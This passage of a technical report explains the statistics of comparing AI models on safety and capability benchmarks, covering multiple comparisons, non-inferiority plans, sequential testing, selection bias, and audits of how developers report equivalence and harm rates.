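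A correction also makes a real loss of safety harder to find. A developer searching 40 categories for new problems could leave the p-values uncorrected, expect about two false alarms, and retest every flagged category on fresh prompts. The FDA similarly requires no correction for exploratory outcomes, because companies generally do not base conclusions on them.

### Better on one benchmark or no worse on all

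Whether several tests need a correction for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. If a developer will announce an improvement when a model does better on at least one of five benchmarks, the tests need a correction because each one adds another chance of a false positive. If the developer claims that the model is no worse on any of the five, the tests don't need a correction because all of them must pass.

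The intersection-union principle applies when the overall claim requires the model to pass all five tests. If the model's true loss on one benchmark exceeds the margin, it passes that test at most 2.5% of the time with a 95% interval. Requiring it to pass the other four tests as well cannot raise the chance of a false claim. *Power analysis for cluster randomized trials with continuous coprimary endpoints* notes that the approach extends to non-inferiority tests.

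The FDA applies the same rule to migraine drugs, which may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. It does not let companies relax the 5% threshold to 6% or 7% to make up for having to pass both tests, because each symptom matters in its own right.

Requiring every benchmark to pass reduces power. If five independent tests each have 80% power, all five pass only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time. Restoring 80% overall requires 95.6% power in each test, which takes about 72% more items per benchmark. *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?* gives figures for a medical trial that needs 64 patients per group with one outcome. With two outcomes, it needs 78 per group if success on either is enough and 83 if both must succeed.

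Positive correlation between the tests would reduce the loss of power, but developers should not count on this when the benchmarks contain different questions. Even if the true difference between two models is similar on two mathematics tests, the sampling error from the choice of questions on one test is unrelated to that on the other.

Adding benchmarks makes it easier to find at least one improvement and harder to show that nothing got worse. A developer who chooses the list after seeing the results can exploit both effects, so the plan should fix the list in advance.

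### A complete plan for a safety measure

A developer who adds a safety measure usually wants to claim that it makes the model safer without an important loss of capability or a large rise in wrongful refusals. This claim requires a superiority test for safety and non-inferiority tests for capability and refusals. In the plan below, both versions of the model answer the same items, and each test uses a 95% interval. The refusal test uses harmless requests on sensitive topics, since ordinary conversations would need a smaller margin.

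| Test | Expected result | Discordance rate | Margin | Items for 80% power in this test | Items for 80% power in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate is lower | Falls from 10% to 5% | 10% | None | 306 | 457 |
| Capability is non-inferior | Loss of 0.5 pp | 10% | 2 pp | 3,488 | 5,207 |
| Benign refusals are non-inferior | Rise of 0.2 pp | 2% | 1 pp | 2,452 | 3,662 |

With the smaller samples, the chance that all three tests pass is only 51%, even if every expectation is correct. The larger samples give each test about 93% power and raise the chance that all three pass to 80%. Related prompts and judge errors would increase the required sample sizes further.

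The developer can reduce the total number of items by giving the test that needs the fewest items more power than the others. With 717 harmful prompts instead of 457, the superiority test has 99% power. The other two tests then need only about 90% power each, so the 260 extra harmful prompts save roughly 950 items on those tests.

The plan should also state what happens when only some tests pass.

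| Unsafe rate lower | Capability non-inferior | Refusals non-inferior | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Release the measure and make the full claim |
| Yes | Yes | No | Make the measure less cautious, then retest |
| Yes | No | Yes | Change the training to recover capability, then retest |
| Yes | No | No | Keep the old version and redesign the measure |
| No | Yes | Yes | Keep the old version, since the measure has no proven benefit |
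| No | One or both fail | One or both fail | Drop the measure |

If a non-inferiority test fails but the confidence interval includes the margin, a larger test on fresh items may be a better next step than changing the model. The plan should limit the number of retests, because each one is another chance to pass by luck. A developer with an urgent safety problem may release a safety measure that failed the capability test, but should report the loss instead of claiming that capability was preserved.

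### Testing in a fixed order

When the full claim fails, the developer may still want to announce the parts that succeeded. Reporting whichever tests passed brings back the multiplicity problem, because any of the three could then produce a false claim. One solution is Holm's correction. Another is what the FDA calls the fixed-sequence method, in which the tester sets the order of the tests beforehand, runs each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure.

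With the larger samples and the order in the table, the developer would establish the safety gain 93% of the time, both the gain and preserved capability 86% of the time, and all three claims 80% of the time. Testing in order does not change the chance of establishing all three, but an early failure blocks every later claim. If the refusal test came first and failed, the developer could not formally claim that the model was safer, however strong the evidence.

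The order of tests also matters when a developer hopes to show that capability improved. On a single benchmark, testing for superiority after non-inferiority needs no correction, but the FDA warns that a correction is needed once the plan includes a second outcome. The superiority test then needs its own place in the order or its own share of the 5% error rate.

### Why one averaged score can hide a loss

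Averaging the results into one score avoids multiplicity because it needs only one test, but it can hide losses on individual benchmarks. Suppose a safety measure lowers the unsafe rate by 6 points, lowers accuracy by 3 and raises benign refusals by 1.5. With equal weights, the average score improves by half a point, even though the changes in accuracy and benign refusals both exceed the margins set in the plan.

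The FDA accepts combined outcomes in drug trials, partly because they make rare events easier to study, but wants companies to examine every component. It warns that a combined result can look favourable while the most important component gets worse. In RENAAL, a kidney trial, the combined outcome was death, kidney failure or a doubling of a blood marker. Doublings of the marker made up 52% of the first events and deaths 29%. A safety score that counts every harmful response equally has the same weakness, since common but mild failures can outweigh rare and serious ones.

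Kübler and colleagues offer three tests for a loss across several benchmarks. The pooled test treats all the questions as one large benchmark and works best when the loss is widespread. The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss and uses simulation to correct for selecting it. Fisher's method combines the benchmarks' p-values and performs reasonably well whether the loss is widespread or concentrated.

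The three tests can give different results. For a Llama model with 8-bit weights, the pooled test gave p = 0.21, while the other two gave about 0.013. The pooled test may have missed a loss on one benchmark, or the low p-values may be due to chance, since Kübler and colleagues report 17 such comparisons. They flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05, which guarantees only that the false positive rate is at most 15%, although the rate in their simulations was usually lower. All three methods test for a loss, so they cannot replace the non-inferiority tests in the plan.

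### Kotawala's leaderboard results

Public leaderboards involve many comparisons at once. Kotawala examined 40 comparisons among five models on the first Open LLM Leaderboard, and nine between adjacently ranked models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro. He calls a comparison unresolved if the benchmark has too few questions to detect the observed gap with 80% power.

| Method | Unresolved, 40 leaderboard pairs | Unresolved, 9 MMLU-Pro neighbours |
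|---|---|---|
| One test per pair, fixed size | 11 | 4 |
| Bonferroni or Holm | 14 | 4 |
| Valid under continuous checking | 14 | 5 |
| Allowing for clustering by subject | Not calculated | 6 |

On the first leaderboard, all seven gaps of up to 2 points and four of the ten gaps between 2 and 5 points were unresolved. Every larger gap was resolved. Correcting for 40 comparisons multiplies the required number of questions by 2.11, which left three more pairs unresolved.

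Kotawala's standard for resolving a gap corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005, so an unresolved gap may still be statistically significant at the 0.05 level. For example, the eighth and ninth models on MMLU-Pro differ by 0.86 points, with p = 0.0078. This difference is not significant under Bonferroni's correction for nine tests, which sets a limit of 0.0056, but it is significant under Holm's, where the limit for the sixth-smallest p-value is 0.0125.

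The effect of correction also depends on which comparisons are counted. Kotawala notes that correcting for all 45 pairs among the ten models, instead of the nine neighbouring pairs, leaves the four unresolved verdicts unchanged. By his figures, it would also leave a fifth pair unresolved, because distinguishing the fifth and sixth models takes 5,787 questions without a correction and about 12,400 with this one, while MMLU-Pro has 12,032.

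Clustering has the largest effect. Without it, resolving the 6.6-point gap between the fourth and fifth models would need about 430 questions. Treating the 14 subjects as families raises the requirement to 13,621, because the gap comes mainly from certain subjects. This adjustment is appropriate only if the claim extends to subjects outside the test. Otherwise, the original count of four unresolved pairs is better. The result also depends on the grouping: splitting each subject in half leaves five pairs unresolved, and grouping questions by difficulty leaves all nine unresolved.

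### Checking the results before the test is finished

A tester who checks the results after every batch of prompts and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 will get too many false positives. With five equally spaced checks, the false-positive rate is about 14%. With unlimited checks and prompts, the tester would eventually find a significant difference between any two equally safe models.

Group sequential tests prevent repeated checks from raising the overall false positive rate by using a stricter limit at each check than a single test would. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies Pocock's version, which medical researchers have used since the 1970s, to comparisons of AI models. This version uses the same limit every time, so with five checks, a difference is significant if p is below about 0.016 at any of them. Detecting a fall from 10% to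 5% then takes up to about 530 prompts per model, compared with 432 for a single check. If the fall is real, more than half of tests would stop by the third check, after about 320 prompts per model. The tester should put the prompts in random order so that an early batch does not come mostly from one harm category.

Arviv and colleagues tested their approach on stored results for 206 models that process images and text. Stopping once the interval extended no more than 2.5 points either way saved 80% of the evaluation cost. They also propose stopping when the difference between two models falls within an equivalence margin, but this supports an equivalence claim only if the whole adjusted interval lies within the margin. Testers can stop early for any reason, but they must set the maximum number of checks in advance. The adjustment for repeated checks does not cover comparisons among many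 models, which Arviv and colleagues set aside.

Leaderboards have no planned end, so they need a method that allows any number of checks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical methods, explains one such method, based on e-values, as a bet against the hypothesis that models A and B are equally safe. The bettor starts with a stake of 1 unit and bets on each prompt where exactly one model is unsafe. For example, the stake might grow by 40% whenever only A is unsafe and shrink by 40% whenever only B is. If the models are equally safe, the bet is fair, and the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every prompt and declare a difference once the stake reaches 20 units.

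In the earlier paired example, A alone was unsafe on seven prompts and B alone on two. The stake would be 1.4⁷ × 0.6², or 3.8 units, far below the 20 needed. Even if every discordant prompt favoured B, it would take nine to grow the stake from 1 unit to 20. The tester may change the size of each bet, but only before seeing its result.

The betting method lets a comparison continue indefinitely, but in Kotawala's simulations it needed on average 1.84 to 2.32 times as many questions as a fixed-size test. Its false-positive rate was 3.5% to 4.3%. A developer who can plan five checks should use a group sequential test and keep the betting method for comparisons with no planned end. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses the betting method to build a full ranking.

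### Choosing the best checkpoint, judge or prompt

Selection can bias a result even when the developer reports only one test. Suppose ten checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different points in training, all have a true unsafe rate of 10%. The developer tests each on 500 prompts and releases the one with the lowest score. If the errors in the ten scores are unrelated, the lowest will average about 7.9%, and the developer would report a 2-point improvement that does not exist. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint makes the errors more alike, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

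Choosing among judges or system prompts after seeing the scores has a similar effect, and the differences in score can be much larger. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests of AI agents, the wording of the system prompt alone changed the share of safe actions by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer who tries several prompts and reports only the best score could make an ineffective safety measure look excellent. The plan should name the judge and the system prompt, or the report should give results for every combination tried.

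Testing on held-out prompts corrects the selection bias from choosing among several options. The developer chooses a checkpoint, judge and system prompt on one set of prompts, then runs a single test on a second set not used during development. That test needs no correction for the number of options tried, because the developer did not use its prompts to choose among them.

Testing on new prompts can also show that a model does well only on public ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models, which detect harmful requests before they reach a chatbot. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it classified 91.0% of public prompts correctly and only 33.8% of new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy was only 6.5 points lower on new prompts than on public ones.

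Young suggests that some guardrails may have seen the public prompts in training. The new prompts also used different disguises, such as corporate scenarios and research requests, so they may have been harder. Sampling error cannot explain a drop of 57 points, even with only 145 new prompts. To separate the two explanations, a tester would need new prompts in the same style as the public ones.

If a developer sees a poor result on held-out prompts, changes the model and runs the same prompts again, those prompts have become part of development, and the final test needs a new set.

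## Checking what published reports disclose

A reader can check a benchmark claim only if the report gives the counts, pairing and margin behind it. Singh looked for these in claims about compressed models, and Kaur looked for them in leading developers' safety documents.

### Singh's audit of 17 claims

Along with the discordance rates for compressed models, Singh published an audit of 17 claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. Seven came from papers that introduce compression methods, seven from official model cards or blogs, and three from vendors of software that runs models. Singh fixed the protocol in July 2026, before calculating any results.

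A claim qualified if a sentence or table caption used wording from a list Singh had fixed beforehand to describe the compressed model as equivalent to the original or negligibly different. Singh included every qualifying claim from the chosen sources. One was later excluded because its recorded quotation did not appear in the source and had come from a table cell, which left 16 claims.

| What the audit looked for | Claims, out of 16 |
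|---|---|
| A margin stated in advance | 0 |
| Question-by-question results for the tasks in the claim | 0 |
| Question-by-question results for other tasks only | 3 |
| A number for the measured change | 6 |
| Only words such as "negligible" or "matches" | 10 |
| Enough information to assess the sample size | 11 |

All six numbers were results, such as the share of the original model's score that the compressed model kept. Such a share can seem more precise than it is. In the earlier example where accuracy fell from 80.0% to 79.2%, the model kept 99% of its score, yet the data were compatible with a loss of 2.8 points.

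Singh could not assess five of the claims numerically. Four of the sources left out something essential, such as the number of questions or the original model's score. Two of these four, which Singh says are among the most cited results in the field, show their main evidence only as a chart image. The fifth source, the paper that introduced the compression method AWQ, reported enough, but its claim concerned image captions graded on a scale, and Singh's calculation handles only answers that are right or wrong.

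For the other 11, Singh asked whether the test had enough questions to show equivalence within 2 points. None of the sources reported a discordance rate, so Singh borrowed rates from similar compressed models. Ten of the 11 tests were large enough. The exception was in the paper that introduced GPTQ, another compression method. Its test had 1,838 questions but needed 2,010. This result is uncertain because it would reverse if the discordance rate were 11.8% instead of the assumed 13.0%.

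With the earlier correction to Singh's formula, the GPTQ paper would have needed about 2,780 questions. The correction does not change the result for the other ten papers, which also passed when a 1-point margin quadrupled the number of questions required.

Most of the tests that Singh could assess were large enough, and the main failing was in the reporting. The result of a large enough test still has to pass a comparison against a non-inferiority margin. Outsiders cannot make that comparison without the question-by-question results, which would fit in a file of a few megabytes. Singh considers leaving them out worse than using a small sample, which a developer can fix by adding questions.

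The audit also shows that preregistration leaves some room for judgement. Singh's count of undersized tests went from one to five, then to four, then back to one. The higher counts came from treating each source's largest reported loss as its margin. Singh withdrew that reading after the count of four had been public for ten days, because a measured loss is not a limit that anyone had chosen. The dated amendments let readers follow each change.

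The audit covers compression, not safety training, and 16 claims are too few to estimate how common these omissions are. Two separate sessions of a language model extracted the details, and Singh resolved their disagreements without a second human reviewer. The audit assesses the evidence for the claims, not whether they are true, and Singh thinks several are very probably correct.

The audit probably also missed the least explicit claims, since such an audit would not catch a developer who prints two similar scores and lets readers draw the conclusion. Singh compared six model cards from one publisher that all offered the same kind of evidence. Three made the claim in a sentence, two placed the scores side by side, and one had only a table cell.

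### The same test reported twice

Singh proposes that every claim of equivalence include a margin, a paired test at that margin, the discordance rate, the number of questions used and needed, and the result for each question. Singh reports one experiment in two ways to show the difference this makes. The experiment compared GPTQ with AWQ on a small Qwen model, using 1,000 school mathematics questions and five random samples of calibration text.

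| | Usual report | Report under Singh's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 74.28% and 73.70% | 74.28% and 73.70% |
| Margin | None | 2 pp |
| Difference | 0.58 pp | 0.58 pp in GPTQ's favour; 95% interval from 2.24 pp in GPTQ's favour to 1.34 pp in AWQ's |
| Discordance rate | Not given | 17.66% |
| Questions used and needed | 1,000 used | 1,000 used, 2,730 needed |
| Result for each question | Not released | Released |

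Most readers of the first version would conclude that the methods are interchangeable. The second version, which needed no new experiment, shows that the test was too small to support this conclusion, and the corrected requirement of about 3,780 questions makes the shortfall larger. The second version also gives no formal result on equivalence, because Singh did not calculate the 90% interval that two one-sided tests require.

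### Kaur's review of nine developer documents

Kaur reviewed nine documents that developers published alongside their models between 2023 and May 2025. They cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, three generations of Anthropic's Claude, two of Google's Gemini, and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. The documents gave an exact numerator and denominator for only one harm rate, presumably Claude 2's 4 prompts out of 328, which is the only such count Kaur discusses. None reported the strength of the correlation among related prompts or responses.

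Kaur calls the review preliminary and plans to publish the full version separately. The summary does not give the number of harm rates in the nine documents, so the share with complete counts is unknown. It also can't show whether developers' reporting improved after May 2025.

To fill the gap, Kaur offers a template with 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each model and harm category. About half of the fields ask for basic facts about the test:

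- the harm category and the way testers tried to elicit the harm
- whether one trial is a prompt or a whole red-teaming campaign
- the number of trials, the number of harmful results and the number of responses per prompt
- the correlation within families of prompts, and the effective sample size
- an exact upper limit on the harm rate, and a second one that allows for the correlation
- the minimum detectable effect, chosen in advance, and the power to detect it

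The last item in the template is labelled "observed power", but it uses an effect chosen before the test, so it is not the misleading calculation that Hoenig and Heisey criticised.

Other fields are much harder to fill in. They cover how often the attack succeeds against a model known to have the capability, how often it succeeds against an acceptable model, and whether refusals hold up when testers reword the requests. Kaur writes that developers already hold all the necessary data, but concedes that the success rate against an acceptable model is hard to estimate. Developers could publish the basic facts immediately and add the other fields as they run the experiments.

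The template also has a field for the strongest claim the test supports. Suppose a developer runs AdvBench's 520 prompts, finds no harmful outputs, and suspects the true rate of harmful outputs is about 1 in 10,000. Kaur would have the developer report an upper limit of 1 in 174 for that rate instead of writing that the test found no harmful outputs.

Kaur's template covers a single model's harm rate, so it has no fields for a paired comparison or a margin. Singh's five items cover both, but not related prompts or the number of responses per prompt. When an automated judge assigned the labels, a safety report also needs the judge's error rates, which neither Kaur nor Singh includes.

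### What a reader can work out from incomplete figures

A system card is the document a developer publishes about a new model's behaviour and risks. Suppose one reports that the rate of safe responses rose from 98.4% to 98.9%. With 1,000 separate prompts per model, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from −0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. With 10,000, it runs from 0.2 to 0.8. Unless the card gives the number of prompts, readers can't tell whether the reported rise is a clear improvement or could be noise.

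The percentages give a little information about the sample size. If both models answered the same number of prompts once each, the benchmark can't have had only 100 prompts, because the smallest number that produces both figures after rounding is 182.

Error bars are more informative, because a reader can rearrange the standard error formula:

n = p(1 − p) / SE².

Suppose the card gives the new model's unsafe rate as 1.1% ± 0.3. If 0.3 is the standard error, the test used about 1,210 prompts. If it is half the width of a 95% interval, the test used about 4,640. The card has to specify which it is. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint UK and US evaluation, states in its chart description that the error bars are 95% confidence intervals.

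Two results can differ significantly even if their 95% intervals overlap somewhat, though readers often assume otherwise. For two separate samples with equal standard errors, 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. If the error bars show one standard error instead, bars that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.16.

These calculations treat the two models' results as independent. If both models answered the same prompts, the reader also needs the discordance rate, although the totals alone are sometimes enough to determine significance. With 1,000 shared prompts, an improvement from 98.4% to 98.9% is a net gain of five prompts. Significance under the exact McNemar test requires a net gain of at least six, so this improvement could not be significant however the failures overlapped.

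### Official guidance

In January 2026, NIST published NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance, and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists the draft's three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site covering the US government, NIST asks evaluators in the draft to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims.

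The earlier distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy comes from NIST AI 800-3, the companion report on statistics. NIST asks evaluators to state which of the two a score measures and to disclose their statistical model and its assumptions. It recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. In tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, the mixed models gave narrower intervals than simple averages did.

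This makes disclosure more important, because a developer's interval may then be narrower than the one a reader calculates from the counts. The narrower interval is legitimate if the model's assumptions hold, but readers can judge that only if they know them.

Mixed models can also show how to improve a test. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which models averaged about 83%. Results varied more from question to question on the first, which used small tables of data, while answers to the same question were less consistent on the second, which tested logical arguments. Adding questions would therefore help most on the first task, and collecting repeated answers to each question would help more on the second than on the first.

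The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose guidance it presented in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network advises evaluators to:

- define what they are measuring before they run the test
- use power analysis to judge whether a benchmark has enough items
- check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample
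- record each change they make to the test procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results

The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so readers cannot use it to judge when a claim is justified. It also excludes refusal and jailbreak tests, which account for many of the safety comparisons that developers publish. The network notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show internal validity (the result is sound within the test), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility.

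NIST has since turned to studies of how much AI helps people carry out tasks. In November 2026 it opened a draft for comment until 22 February, as announced in its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

### Cost and leaked prompts

Expense is a weak objection to publishing counts, intervals and discordance rates, because developers already have the data. Software such as *evalci* calculates intervals, paired tests, power and clustered standard errors.

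The objection is stronger when readers ask for a better test, because human labels, repeated attack runs and thousands of new prompts cost money. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to balance statistical power against their budget, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice. A developer who can afford only a small test can still report it fully and make a weaker claim.

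A more serious objection is that published prompts can end up in training data and inflate later models' scores. Prompts and responses about weapons may also be dangerous to release. The network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this contamination, and Kaur wants independent bodies to maintain hidden test sets. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that process images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

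One compromise is to publish each prompt's scores under an identifier that does not reveal its text. An invented example might look like this:

| Prompt | Family | Old model, judge | New model, judge | New model, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0417 | 12 | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| 0418 | 12 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| 0419 | 13 | Safe | Safe | Not checked |

A reader could use such a file to run the paired test, calculate clustered standard errors and estimate the judge's error rates. If the identifiers stay the same between releases, readers can also compare every new model with the same reference. A developer unwilling to release even this file could publish four counts: the prompts on which both models were unsafe, only the old one was, only the new one was, and neither was. Those counts would have shown whether the difference between o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on XSTest was statistically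 significant.

Hidden prompts prevent some checks. Outsiders found the harmless question about dating apps in a set of supposedly harmful requests because they could read the set. With hidden prompts, an independent reviewer would have to inspect a random sample of prompts and responses. Before testing begins, the developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt file, a short code that changes if the file does. This would expose any later substitution of prompts, but not a poor initial choice.

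### A checklist for readers

| Look for | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|
| The number of failures and prompts for each model | Treating a percentage from a few dozen prompts as precise |
| Whether the rate counts prompts or responses, and the attempts allowed | Comparing one attempt per request with the best of 100 |
| An interval for the difference, with its confidence level | Judging a difference by whether two error bars overlap |
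| The discordance rate or the four paired counts | Analysing shared prompts as if they were separate samples |
| The number of prompt families | Counting 25 versions of one template as 25 independent prompts |
| The judge's error rates for each model, checked by people | Mistaking a difference in labelling for a difference in safety |
| A margin, the reason for it and the date it was set | Presenting "no significant drop" as proof that capability was preserved |
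| The planned benchmarks and the number of checkpoints or system prompts tried | Reporting only the comparison that came out best |
| The exact version of the model in each test | Combining one version's safety gain with another version's low refusal rate |
| The number of missing or unreadable answers | Improving a score by leaving out failures |
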